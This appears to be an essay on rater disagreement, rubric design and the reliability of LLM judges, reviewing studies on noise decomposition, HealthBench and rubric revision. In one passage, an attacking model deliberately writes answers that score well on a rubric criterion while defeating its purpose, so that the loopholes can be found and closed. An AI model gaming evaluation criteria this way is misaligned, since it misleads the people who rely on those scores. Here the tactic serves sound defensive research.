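The standard deviations for the separate criteria suggest a halo effect. If the ratings of the elegant essay on the five criteria had been independent, the totals would have had a standard deviation of about 10. The totals actually had a standard deviation of 16, which implies an average correlation of about 0.4 between criteria. Everyone rated the same essay, so the correlation must come from the raters, some of whom were more generous or more impressed across the criteria.

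The experiment doesn't show that rubrics generally reduce agreement. Everyone graded without the rubric first, and the experiment used only one rubric, which the raters found too broad. The closer agreement without the rubric may partly reflect a shared habit of giving a passable essay about 70 out of 100. The data also have oddities. The paper reports 326 participants but 467 grades with the rubric, and at least one rating for citations was 22 out of 15.

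Teaching experience doesn't remove the problem. In Sollerman's *How Raters Differ*, six experienced mathematics teachers rated 74 Swedish students in oral tests, using shared rubrics but without joint practice. They seldom gave exactly the same rating and often differed systematically in their cut-offs, yet they were highly confident in their judgments. Teachers' confidence in their ratings is therefore a poor reason to skip the pilot.

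### What training adds

Lovorn and Rezaei (2011), in *Assessing the Assessment*, repeated the globalization test with 55 current and future teachers who had just attended a two-hour workshop on rubrics. Their grades had a standard deviation of 10.7 for the elegant essay and 9.5 for the complete one, compared with 16 and 14.9 among the untrained raters. They gave the complete essay an average grade of 83, compared with 59 from the untrained raters. But they still gave the elegant essay 67, almost the same as the untrained raters had, and an average of 3.8 points for its nonexistent citations. Lovorn and Rezaei did not assign people to training at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The trained raters distinguished the two essays much better, but they agreed only about as closely as the untrained raters had without a rubric.

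The best-supported method is frame-of-reference training. *Beyond rating accuracy* (2024) traces it to a 1981 proposal by Bernardin and Buckley, who wanted an alternative to warning raters about common errors. Trainers explain what good and poor performance look like on each criterion, so that raters share the same idea of performance. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) combined the results of more than four times as many studies as an earlier review and concluded that the method improves accuracy. *Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness Using Performance Schema Accuracy* found that raters trained this way had ideas of performance closer to a reference than raters given other training. The method's success therefore depends on the reference, since good training will also spread trainers' mistaken ideas, for example about what makes an essay clear.

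Short courses don't always work. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* describes an experiment in which 21 physicians scored videos of medical students, some of them after a 90-minute workshop. The workshop had no measurable effect on accuracy, but it made the physicians stricter. *Rater Training in Medical Education* describes a study of eight surgeons in which a video about rating errors didn't improve reliability (0.71 with training and 0.80 without). It also describes a study in which 44 surgeons took either a long or a short course. Their accuracy was 88% and 80% respectively, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few raters, these studies could have missed useful effects. Small trials can also exaggerate the effects of training. *Effect of standardized training on the reliability of the Cochrane risk* describes a trial that randomly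 assigned beginners to full or minimal training in judging medical studies. It notes that the groups may have differed from the start and that minimal training may have discouraged people.

Studies that compare the same raters before and after training need care. In *Effects of Rater Training on the Assessment of L2 English Oral Proficiency*, Sundqvist, Sandlund and colleagues (2020) trained 11 Swedish teachers who grade 12-year-olds' spoken English. The teachers learned how strict they were compared with the group and with official grades. They then worked in small groups, where they graded recordings individually, opened an envelope containing the official grades and comments, and discussed the differences.

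The intraclass correlation for the overall grade rose from 0.58 to 0.83, but exact agreement rose only from 36.0% to 39.5%, and differences in severity between the teachers grew. The teachers had become more consistent in how they ranked pupils, but not in where they set their cut-offs. Some of the rise in the correlation may be due to the recordings. Judging by the official grades, the pupils in the second test varied about 40% more in ability than those in the first, which would raise the correlation from 0.58 to about 0.66 even if the teachers had not changed.

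Some of what training teaches, such as the meaning of the scale values, could go on the form. In *Grant Peer Review*, 74% of trained reviewers' answers about these meanings were correct, compared with 35% of untrained reviewers' answers.

### Checking for drift

Raters can also change after training. *Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics* describes inexperienced raters of speeches who gradually paid less attention to the rubric and more to things it didn't mention, such as whether a speaker used note cards. This change, called drift, can be hard to notice because teachers who work together may drift in the same direction and continue to agree.

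One safeguard is to require raters to meet a standard before they start. In *Development and Evaluation of a Component Level Implementation Fidelity Rating System*, trainees rated at least six videotaped therapy sessions and had to reach an average intraclass correlation above 0.70 with a lead rater. One trainee never reached that level and contributed no ratings. The others had regular checks afterwards.

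Having two teachers rate some of the same essays reveals drift only if they drift apart. The school should therefore also mix in essays that already have an agreed rating, without telling teachers which ones. Suppose a teacher normally matches the agreed rating 90% of the time, and the school investigates whenever the teacher matches on 15 or fewer of 20 such essays. This rule would lead to a false alarm about 4% of the time and detect a fall to 70% about three times in four. Teachers can also re-rate some of the essays they rated earlier. In *Validation of the modified Fresno Test*, two raters re-scored 22 tests after two weeks, a sample size chosen to distinguish a correlation of 0.80 from one of 0.50.

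An LLM judge's ratings can change when the provider updates the model or someone edits the prompt. The same set of essays with agreed ratings can reveal this too.

### Writing decisions down

Discussion can raise agreement without improving the rubric. Suppose Anna and Ben disagree about an essay that quotes a long passage of Shakespeare. The criterion allows a reader to reread one paragraph, and Ben counted the quotation as a second reread paragraph. After they decide that quotations don't count, they agree about such essays. But Clara, a new teacher, reads the same rubric and counts the quotation. Neither she nor an LLM judge that receives only the rubric can infer Anna and Ben's rule from the text.

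If the school retests only Anna and Ben, it will conclude that the criterion is clear. It should also measure how well Clara agrees with them. If she agrees with them much less than they agree with each other, they may be relying largely on shared interpretations that aren't written in the instrument. Kasper and colleagues recruited new raters for each pretest, which guards against this problem. The WellSAT WSCC raters met during the pilot to settle unclear cases, so some of their later agreement could rest on decisions that were never added to the written guide.

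The teachers can also settle on the wrong answer in discussion, for example because Anna is more senior or more confident. The school should keep each teacher's original ratings, because it can't tell from the agreed ratings how often the teachers would have agreed on their own.

A written record lets Clara see what the others decided. For each disputed essay, it should contain the relevant passage, the original ratings, the interpretation behind each one, the decision and the reason for it. Clara will need the reason when she meets cases that the decision doesn't cover. For example, if quotations don't count because the pupil didn't write them, a difficult passage copied from the exam question shouldn't count either. When similar cases keep coming up, the school should add a rule to the rubric and recheck any essays rated before the change.

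## Finding out what causes the disagreement

The school can use a pilot to find out which essays and criteria its teachers disagree on, but a new definition of clarity won't help if Ben is simply strict or the essays are close calls. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) distinguishes five sources of bad ratings. Raters may not follow the instructions, the instructions may leave something out, the item may leave something out, the answer may depend on the rater's values, or the wrong raters may be doing the job (such as an AI model answering a question about human preferences). The paper cites a study in which project managers treated low agreement as carelessness and refused to pay large numbers of raters, which does nothing to fix unclear instructions.

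### The sign each cause leaves

| Cause | Sign in the ratings | How to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unclear criterion | Raters split much more often on this criterion than on others | Ask raters on both sides what they took it to mean |
| Overlapping options | Raters confuse the same two neighboring options, in both directions | Have new raters match sample items to the options |
| Strict or lenient rater | Nearly all of one rater's disagreements go the same way | Compare raters' pass rates on the same items |
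| Borderline item | Raters split on it but agree on clearly better and worse items | Ask which other rating each would accept |
| Underdescribed item | Raters split on it under several criteria and assume different facts | Add the missing facts and have other raters judge it |
| Inconsistent rater | The rater gives the same item different ratings | Repeat some items without saying so |

In *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026) looked for the first two signs in companies' sales documents. Experts wanted to put each sentence into one category, such as "performance and efficiency" or "user experience and brand value", and wrote nine yes/no criteria to define the categories. Five language models applied every criterion to 4,699 sentences. For each criterion, Rair and colleagues counted only sentences on which at least one model answered "yes", because otherwise a criterion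 that rarely applies would look reliable.

The models were unanimous on 44.9% of these sentences for the perceived quality criterion and split three to two on 23.3%. For the mandatory requirements criterion, they were unanimous on only 20.1% and split three to two on 38.2%. That criterion didn't specify whether a requirement had to be legal, contractual or operational.

Overlap between categories was a separate problem. Of the sentences that fit any category, 44.6% fit at least two. If a sentence says that a product is both faster and more pleasant to use, raters can agree on every criterion and still choose different categories, so they need a rule for ties or permission to mark both. The 44.6% is a generous count, because a category fit if even one of five models answered "yes" to one of its three criteria. But five procurement experts who categorized a sample also had the most trouble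 with the two categories that overlapped most. They split between those two on 37.5% of sentences, compared with 16.5% and 14.9% for the other pairs. The experts did not apply the nine criteria, so the study can't show whether people also find the criterion on mandatory requirements unclear.

Confusion between two neighboring options produces a different pattern of disagreement from carelessness. Raters in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) labeled political texts in Setswana, and throughout the project they confused "negative" with "neutral" more than any other pair. Indirect criticism falls between the two. In the later batches, kappa dropped because raters began to confuse every pair of labels more often, which the paper attributes partly to raters working on autopilot. A better definition of "neutral" might have reduced the confusion between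 "negative" and "neutral", but not the later increase across all pairs.

A strict or lenient rater is easier to spot. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator found stigma in 66.7% of items, while the two returning annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The published agreement coefficients imply that the new annotator disagreed with each of them on about 45% of items. Disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in the gap between two raters' rates, so gaps of 37 and 42 points mean that the new annotator was the one who found stigma in about nine in ten of the disagreements. The new annotator could have had either a lower cut-off for the same idea of stigma or a broader idea of what stigma is, since both would produce this pattern.

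Low agreement in one batch may also be poor evidence about the guidelines. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a study of arguments with unstated parts, reports Krippendorff's alphas from 0.218 to 0.753 across batches of the same task under the same guidelines. The difference came mainly from who had rated each batch. A school that piloted its rubric with only one pair of teachers could likewise get high or low agreement depending on which teachers it chose.

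### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Variance decomposition measures how much each source contributes to the spread of the ratings. Suppose two teachers, Anna and Ben, each give four essays a rating out of 10, then rate them again a month later. The table shows the average of each teacher's two ratings for each essay.

| Essay | Anna | Ben | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
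| 2 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The essays' averages lie 2, 0, 0 and 2 points from the overall average of 5. The mean of the squared distances is 2, which is the variance due to the essays. The rest of the variation is what Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call noise in their 2021 book of that name. It has three parts:

- **Level noise** is the difference between raters' averages. Anna's average is one point above 5 and Ben's is one point below, which gives a variance of 1.
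- **Pattern noise** is what remains when a rater reacts to particular items differently from other raters. Given the essay averages and Anna's generosity, she should have given essays 2 and 3 a 6. She gave them a 7 and a 5, and Ben deviated in the opposite direction. The variance is 0.5.
- **Occasion noise** is a rater's inconsistency over time. If each teacher's two ratings of an essay always lay one point above and one point below the average in the table, the variance is 1.

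The total is 4.5, so noise accounts for 2.5/4.5, or 56%, of the variation. With so few ratings, some of the apparent pattern would be due to chance, which statisticians correct for. We can separate pattern noise from occasion noise only because the teachers rated the essays more than once.

Each kind of noise needs a different remedy. The school could remove level noise by adjusting for each teacher's average and reduce occasion noise by averaging repeated ratings. Neither would help with pattern noise, which requires more teachers or better shared criteria.

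Splitting disagreement into level, pattern and occasion noise shows where it is, but this is only a clue to its cause, because faulty wording can appear as any of the three. If Anna likes essay 2 for its plain sentences and Ben dislikes its muddled argument, the ambiguity of "clear" appears as pattern noise. A vague cut-off can appear as level noise if one teacher is always stricter, and overlapping options can appear as occasion noise if teachers choose between them at random.

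*Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey that shows two of these kinds of noise at once. Surgeons gave opinions on 19 test cases and later judged the same cases again. On eight cases, 20–29% of them reversed their opinion, and on one case more than 40% did. The surgeons also disagreed with each other. On eight cases, fewer than 70% gave the more popular answer. If this disagreement had been pure occasion noise, with every surgeon equally likely to give the popular answer, at least 42% would have reversed themselves on each of these eight cases. Only one case had a reversal rate above 40%, so stable differences between surgeons must have contributed to the disagreement on at least seven.

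Researchers seldom collect the repeated ratings this requires. Harvey and colleagues cite a search of more than 80,000 language research papers that found 56 reporting how consistently raters agreed with their own earlier ratings. One person they interviewed, who had managed several annotation projects, doubted that anyone had ever checked.

### Physicians' disagreement in HealthBench

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) is the largest decomposition of rubric-based ratings. It analyzes 60,896 judgments in which 186 physicians decided whether chatbot responses to medical questions met a criterion. The judgments cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one response with one of 34 criteria, and nearly all cases were judged by exactly two physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They passed 77% of responses, so two physicians giving random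 verdicts at that rate would have disagreed about 35% of the time.

Borgohain and Mariathas first divided the variance in the verdicts by source. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, which means responses met some criteria much more often than others. The physician accounted for 2.4%, and neither factor explained the remaining 81.8%.

They describe this remainder as pattern noise plus occasion noise, but it must also include differences between responses that the physicians agree on. Their model has no term for the case, so if two physicians both pass one response and both fail another, that difference goes into the remainder. In yes/no data, the variance between raters of the same case is half the rate at which pairs disagree. Here that variance is about 0.11, out of a total variance of 0.18. Disagreement therefore makes up roughly 60% of the variance in verdicts, and agreed differences between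 responses make up a little over 20%.

The 2.4% for physicians also understates how much strictness matters, because a difference between two raters' cut-offs changes yes/no verdicts only on items that fall between those cut-offs. If Anna passes 50 of 100 essays and Ben passes 30 of the same 50, all 20 disagreements come from Ben's strictness, but this kind of decomposition would label only a fifth of the disagreement as level noise and the rest as pattern noise. The HealthBench figure implies that physicians' pass rates have a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points, so two physicians differ by about 7 points on average. That gap is small compared with the newcomer's in the stigma study, but it could account for up to a third of the 22.5% disagreement. Removing the votes of seven unusual physicians lowered disagreement by only 0.06 points, so the effect doesn't come from a few extreme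 raters.

Next, Borgohain and Mariathas asked which cases physicians disagreed on. The criterion being rated explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in disagreement, depending on the statistical method. Medical specialty also explained very little. Three language models classified the criteria as factual, procedural or evaluative, and physicians disagreed somewhat more when the wording was evaluative. Wording that was one standard deviation more evaluative raised the odds of disagreement by about 22%, enough to raise a disagreement rate from 22.5% to 26%. The language models agreed only moderately on which criteria were evaluative, which may have hidden a larger effect.

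The clearest differences concerned the conversations. For 8,526 cases, physicians had made a separate group decision about whether the user's question involved uncertainty and, if so, what kind.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disagreement | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (reference) |
| Real medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82–1.25) |
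| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13–3.06) |

Physicians apparently disagreed no more when medicine had no settled answer than when it did, perhaps because they could agree that a good response should admit the uncertainty. They disagreed much more when the user had left out information. A rater who assumes the patient is a healthy adult may pass advice that a rater who assumes the patient is pregnant would fail.

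However, the comparison does not adjust for which criteria the physicians used. If physicians judged the incomplete conversations on harder criteria, such as whether a response asks for the right information, some of the difference would come from those criteria.

### Whether clearer criteria would have helped

Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that better rubrics alone will not raise the maximum level of agreement, and that filling gaps in the conversations is more promising. Their results are strong evidence against the idea that a few badly written criteria cause most of the disagreement, but much weaker evidence that clearer wording in general doesn't help.

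These percentages understate how much rates of disagreement differ. Two raters giving yes/no verdicts either agree or disagree on each case, and most of the variation in such an outcome is chance even when the underlying rates differ a lot. If the criterion explains 3.9% of the variance, rates of disagreement have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points across criteria. Physicians would disagree on about 14% of cases with a criterion one standard deviation better than average, and on about 31% with one that much worse. Uncertainty in the conversation explained 3.4% of the variance, slightly less than the criterion did, although missing information more than doubled the odds of disagreement, so it is inconsistent to call one of these effects promising and dismiss the other.

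The study also compares existing criteria without rewriting any. If all 34 were equally vague, the choice of criterion would explain none of the variance in disagreement, even if better wording could have prevented all the disagreement. Physicians had already vetted the criteria, which probably removed the worst ones and made the rest more alike. As the cut-off model predicts, vagueness divides raters mainly on borderline cases, so the analysis would attribute much of its effect to the cases rather than the criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians agreed most on clearly good responses, but they measured quality and agreement from the same verdicts, which partly guarantees the result.

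Changing the instructions while keeping the items the same avoids these problems. When Röttger and colleagues did this with hate speech, detailed guidelines raised agreement sharply. No comparable experiment exists for HealthBench, and medical advice may be harder to write rules for. It is still sobering that physicians disagreed on more than a fifth of cases after a careful drafting process.

Raters may also need a better criterion when an item is missing information. Real patients leave things out, and removing incomplete questions from a benchmark would stop it from testing how a chatbot handles them. The criterion could instead describe a good response when the patient's age or medication is unknown, just as the school's criterion covers unfinished essays.

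No physician judged the same HealthBench case twice, so nobody can say how much of the disagreement any change could remove. Borgohain and Mariathas guess that occasion noise, which is variation in one rater's judgments of the same case at different times, might make up 20–40% of the remaining disagreement. They base this on a study in which pathologists re-examined biopsies with abnormal but not cancerous cells and repeated their own diagnosis 53% of the time.

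### Criteria that divide two LLM judges

Rao and Callison-Burch compared types of criterion in the *Autorubric* experiments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judged reports by three AI research systems on 931 yes/no criteria, which gave 2,793 pairs of verdicts. Keywords in each criterion determined its type, and a criterion could have more than one type.

| Type of criterion | Pairs of verdicts | Disagreement |
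| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantities | 30 | 36.7% |
| Critical analysis | 513 | 27.9% |
| All criteria | 2,793 | 21.5% |
| Comparison | 597 | 19.8% |
| Enumeration | 27 | 14.8% |
| Depth | 84 | 14.3% |

Criteria for critical analysis, such as whether a report assesses the limitations of a method, divided the judges more often than the other criteria did (27.9% against 20.0%). That fits the idea that evaluative wording leaves more to the rater, but the rest of the table fits it poorly. Criteria about quantities should be easy to check, yet they divided the judges most often, while criteria about "depth", which sounds vague, divided them least. Both groups are small, and keywords are a crude guide to what a criterion requires. Rao and Callison-Burch caution that the breakdown is descriptive and doesn't establish that rewriting criteria would improve reliability.

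Gemini's leniency also contributed to the disagreement. In 452 of the 600 disagreements (75%), Gemini passed a report that Claude failed. If a more lenient cut-off had been the only cause, Gemini would have passed the report in all 600.

### An LLM judge that disagrees with itself

An LLM judge can rate the same item again with no memory of its first answer, so its occasion noise is easy to measure. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) gave three open models the same prompts three times with the same settings. The table shows each model's agreement with itself (Krippendorff's alpha) when it checked summaries for factual errors and when it chose the better of two chatbots.

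| Judge | Summaries (SummaC) | Chatbots (MT-Bench) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.326 | 0.265 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.628 | 0.507 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.788 | 0.563 |

Even Qwen gave the same verdict all three times on only 61.3% of the chatbot comparisons. But Norman and colleagues found that a smaller Qwen 3 model was nearly perfectly consistent when it compared chatbot answers. Newer models may also do better.

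Taking the majority answer from three runs raised accuracy on the summaries by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. Haldar and Hockenmaier also tried turning off random sampling, so that each model always gave the same answer. They report that this hurts accuracy, but the drop was only 0.2 to 0.7 points, no more than the ordinary variation between runs. A better reason to be cautious about turning off sampling is that a model may still be almost as likely to give a different answer, and its single repeated answer no longer shows this.

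Repeated runs can separate a judge's inconsistency from its stable differences with other judges. If two judges answer "yes" to an item with probabilities a and b, they disagree with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). This equals the average of the rates at which each judge changes its answer between runs, plus (a − b)². Suppose two judges disagree on 20% of essays, and one changes its answer between runs on 6% of essays and the other on 10%. Inconsistency then accounts for 8 of the 20 percentage points. Stable differences account for the other 12, and more runs will not remove them.

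In *MÖVE*, most of the disagreement came from stable differences between the judges. When the developers ran each judge ten times, its scores for the same sample had a standard deviation of about 0.05. Scores from the three judges had a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.22, depending on the measure. Inconsistency within each judge explains less than a fifth of the variance between judges. Part of the rest was a constant difference between the judges' scores. On faithfulness to the source, for instance, Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.898 and GPT-4o mini averaged 0.823.

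Pooling scores from different judges before measuring their inconsistency mixes each judge's inconsistency with differences between the judges. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports 50 runs of two models on 29 questions and attributes 44.7% of the variance in scores to random variation between runs. But its reliability figures for the separate judges imply error shares of only about 42% (GPT-4o mini) and 23% (GPT-4.1 mini). The pooled figure should lie between these two, so the 44.7% probably also includes differences between the judges.

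Small changes to the prompt are another source of variation. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, gave seven models an original prompt and three trivial variants, with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here it separates an item's quality, θ, from the way a prompt turns quality into a rating. The probability of a rating of at least k is

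1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

Each prompt has its own cut-offs, βₖ, and its own α, which measures how sharply ratings respond to quality. Each item's quality, θ, is the same across all four prompts. If the wording of the prompt affects the ratings, α and the cut-offs will differ between prompts. If the judge can't tell the items apart, the estimates of θ will be uncertain.

The two problems often occurred separately. Judges of AI-generated images were very sensitive to the wording, yet 80–96% of the variance in their quality estimates reflected differences between images rather than uncertainty. In ratings of how understandable chatbot replies were, that share was only 34–53% across all models. Choi and colleagues attribute low values to the models, but these values could also be low because nearly all the replies were understandable, which would leave little difference to detect.

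This method can't replace repeated runs because Choi and colleagues changed the prompt and set the models to give their most predictable answers. They therefore measured sensitivity to wording, not occasion noise. Their θ is only the quality a judge perceives consistently across prompts, so it includes any consistent bias.

Stable differences between judges matter more as a benchmark grows, because random variation averages out over many items but a judge's leniency does not. *CyclicJudge* (2026) estimates that constant differences between judges accounted for more than 94% of the variance in overall MT-Bench scores under its default settings. A constant difference does not change the ranking of systems if the same judge scores them all. In the *Autorubric* experiments, however, Gemini 3 Flash was more lenient to some research systems than to others. It scored OpenAI's system 0.151 higher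 than Claude did but xAI's only 0.039 higher, so the gap between the two systems was 0.041 with Claude as the judge and 0.153 with Gemini. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that only adding judges, not items, reduces this kind of error.

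## Revising a rubric for LLM judges and testing whether it improved

Running LLM judges more times doesn't remove stable differences between them, so a school that wants its judges to agree more may try changing the rubric. In one shortcut, several judges rate a batch of essays, software finds the clauses that lead to disagreement, and another model rewrites them. If the judges agree more afterwards, the school keeps the new wording. This is appealing because it doesn't require human ratings, which are usually the slowest and most expensive part of testing a rubric.

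Some of the rules that He et al. rewrote produced near-unanimity because they had become easier to satisfy. A rewrite that avoids this problem can still lead judges to agree on an interpretation that nobody intended.

### Rewriting the clauses that divide the judges

Han and Kim tested the shortcut in October 2026. An editor model (Claude Opus 5.5) splits a rubric into clauses, and five judges mark each clause as passed, failed or not applicable on a development set of about a fifth of the items. A clause's disagreement rate is the share of the ten pairs of judges whose verdicts differ. For each quality that the judges rate, the editor rewrites up to half of the clauses, and at most five, starting with those that have the highest disagreement rates. It works from the items on which the judges disagreed and the reasons they gave. If the judges unanimously passed some items and unanimously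 failed others, the new clause also includes up to two pairs of these items as examples.

The five judges were three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They rated news summaries (SummEval), medical conversations (HealthBench) and chatbot replies (USR Topical-Chat), all from datasets that people had already labeled. The editor never saw the human labels.

Huynh and colleagues found that adding context and examples can raise agreement, so a rise after targeted edits wouldn't by itself show that the targeting mattered. To test this, Han and Kim included a control in which the same editor, with the same instructions, rewrote an equal number of clauses that the procedure hadn't selected. They fixed their hypotheses and statistical tests before the evaluation, and counted a rise in Krippendorff's alpha as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% interval excluded zero.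 The study took 129,770 requests to the judges.

These are the results on SummEval for all six versions of the rubric. The last column compares the average of the five judges' scores with the average of three experts' ratings.

| Version of the rubric | Agreement between judges (alpha) | Agreement with experts (tau) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original guideline | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Prompts from a published judging method | 0.541 | 0.506 |
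| Rewritten once, without data on disagreement | 0.570 | 0.501 |
| Split into clauses | 0.556 | 0.480 |
| Split, with disputed clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Split, with other clauses rewritten (control) | 0.572 | 0.516 |

Rewriting the disputed clauses raised alpha by 0.090 over the version that was only split into clauses, while rewriting the others raised it by only 0.016. The judges' disagreements were therefore a good guide to which clauses to edit for increasing consensus. But the rewrite with the highest alpha did not bring the judges closer to the experts.

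The next table gives the main comparisons for all three datasets, with 95% intervals. The measure of agreement with people is tau on SummEval, macro F1 on HealthBench and Spearman's correlation on USR.

| Dataset | Change in alpha from the original | Difference in alpha from the control | Change in agreement with people from the original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
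| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

Neither HealthBench nor USR met the criterion for an effect. Agreement with physicians fell on HealthBench, but the change was not significant after correction for the nine comparisons (p = 0.155).

### Why an editor without labels has to guess

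In Han and Kim's explanation of the SummEval result, a split between judges suggests that a clause has more than one reading, but it doesn't show the editor which one the human raters had in mind. If the editor chooses a different one, the judges will then agree on that reading.

Rewriting an ambiguous clause to allow only one reading need not improve validity on average. Suppose a share s of the judges already read the clause as the human raters did, and the editor chooses that reading with probability q. If every judge follows the rewrite, that share becomes 1 if the editor chose the human raters' reading and 0 otherwise, so the expected change is q − s. The judges become unanimous either way. An editor that is a language model may choose each reading about as often as the judges do. In that case q is about equal to s, and the gains and losses roughly cancel out over many clauses.

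But the SummEval result doesn't prove that this happened. Suppose instead that the rewrite had only removed random errors, which would be a real improvement. If two judges' ratings correlate at r, the average of five judges has a reliability of 5r/(1 + 4r). If we use alpha as an estimate of r, reliability would have risen from 0.87 to 0.90. Correlations with other measures grow with the square root of reliability, so tau would have risen by less than 2%, from 0.501 to about 0.509. This increase is small because averaging five judges had already removed most of the random error. It lies well inside the interval of −0.037 to 0.021.

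The comparison with the control edit is a stronger hint that something went wrong with the targeted edit. Agreement with people was lower after the targeted edit than after the control edit on all three datasets, by 0.022 on SummEval (interval for the difference −0.043 to 0.000), 0.007 on HealthBench and 0.012 on USR. This secondary comparison was planned, but all three intervals include zero, though the SummEval interval only just does.

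The SummEval result also rests on few edits. The editor rewrote six disputed clauses and six control clauses once each, and the evaluation summaries came from 20 news articles. The intervals account for variation in the choice of articles, but not in the choice of clauses or in the rewrites, which might have been better or worse on a second run of the same editor.

Three of the judges and the editor belong to the Claude family, so the editor may have favored wordings that its relatives read alike. That probably isn't the whole explanation. On SummEval, average weighted kappa rose from 0.707 to 0.757 among the Claude judges, but it rose more, from 0.578 to 0.654, among three small judges from different providers. (One small Claude model belongs to both groups.)

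HealthBench was a weak test of the procedure. The editor changed only 5 of 34 criteria, which applied to 15% of the evaluation items, and none of the five had suitable examples. Han and Kim also did not test whether the versions were equivalent, so human agreement may have changed even though they detected no change.

### Deleting criteria instead of rewriting them

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, use the same signal differently and get a more encouraging result. They delete the criteria that divide the judges. Each criterion gets a score of

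(1 + number of responses on which all judges agree) / (2 + number of responses)

and stays in the rubric if the score reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8 and 15 responses, the judges must be unanimous on at least 13. The added 1 and 2 make the score cautious when there is little data, so a criterion with two unanimous verdicts out of two scores only 0.75.

On JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks with human labels, kappa between the judges' majority verdict and those labels rose from 0.604 without deletion to 0.743 with the threshold at 0.8. Chen and colleagues, like Han and Kim, used no human labels to choose what to change.

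However, deleting criteria can raise agreement even if no judge changes a verdict. Suppose a rubric contains "cites two sources", on which judges and teachers have a kappa of 0.9, and "the argument is persuasive", on which they have a kappa of 0.4. Deleting the second criterion raises the average from 0.65 to 0.9, but the school can no longer tell which essays are persuasive. In the financial part of the study, the 0.8 threshold kept 286 of 624 criteria for tasks about decisions and 81 of 195 for tasks about evidence. If the deleted criteria cover something important, the remaining ratings are more reliable but no longer measure it.

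The signal was also weak on the legal tasks, where the correlation between a criterion's score and its agreement with human labels was 0.127. On the financial tasks, where language models supplied the reference labels, the correlation was 0.56 to 0.59. The judges gave positive verdicts 55.6–62.9% of the time, compared with 47.1% for people. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that deletion doesn't fully remove this leniency. The method needs at least three judges, and errors the judges share will make a bad criterion look reliable.

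A school that tries this should at least avoid requiring the judges to agree on every essay. If three judges each make independent errors on 4.5% of essays, all three agree on about 87% of them. The chance that they agree on a criterion for every essay is then about 25% with ten essays and 6% with twenty. A longer test would therefore lead the school to delete more criteria, even though the criteria were no worse.

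### Using human preferences to repair a rubric

Even simple human preferences, without ratings on each criterion, can show which criteria favor the answers people like less. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) starts with pairs of chatbot answers and a record of which answer people preferred. A model extracts possible criteria from the pairs and condenses them into a rubric. The method then keeps only the criteria on which the preferred answer usually scores higher. Length, for example, distinguishes many pairs, but it would be dropped if the longer answer won only half the time.

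They also tried to close loopholes in the rubric. An attacking model wrote answers meant to score well on a criterion while defeating its purpose, and a separate model checked whether the high-scoring answers did defeat it. An editor then revised the criteria, for instance by capping the score of answers with a certain flaw. One version of this repair required that agreement between judges not fall on the development data, and another ignored agreement.

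| Rubric | Agreement between judges (alpha) | Preferences predicted correctly | Attacks that fooled the judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As first generated | 0.531 | 65.0% | 46.4% |
| Criteria selected by preferences | 0.499 | 68.6% | 43.2% |
| Loopholes closed, agreement protected | 0.519 | 64.9% | 36.0% |
| Loopholes closed, agreement ignored | 0.488 | 64.8% | 29.9% |

Each repair improved at least one measure related to validity while alpha fell slightly. Choosing the rubric with the highest alpha would mean keeping the first one, even though it was the easiest to fool. The repairs also addressed different faults, since closing loopholes didn't help the judges predict preferences.

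The preference test used new pairs, so it is a fair check of whether the gain carries over. But preferences don't show people's reasons, so criteria that predict them can still reward something irrelevant. In one of the four datasets, UltraFeedback, the preferences come from an AI model instead of people. When the model that checked the attacks confirmed that an answer had exploited a loophole, a majority of three people agreed only 72.7% of the time. The smallest judge, Qwen3-32B, did worse with the rubric selected by preferences than with no rubric.

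### Errors that judges share

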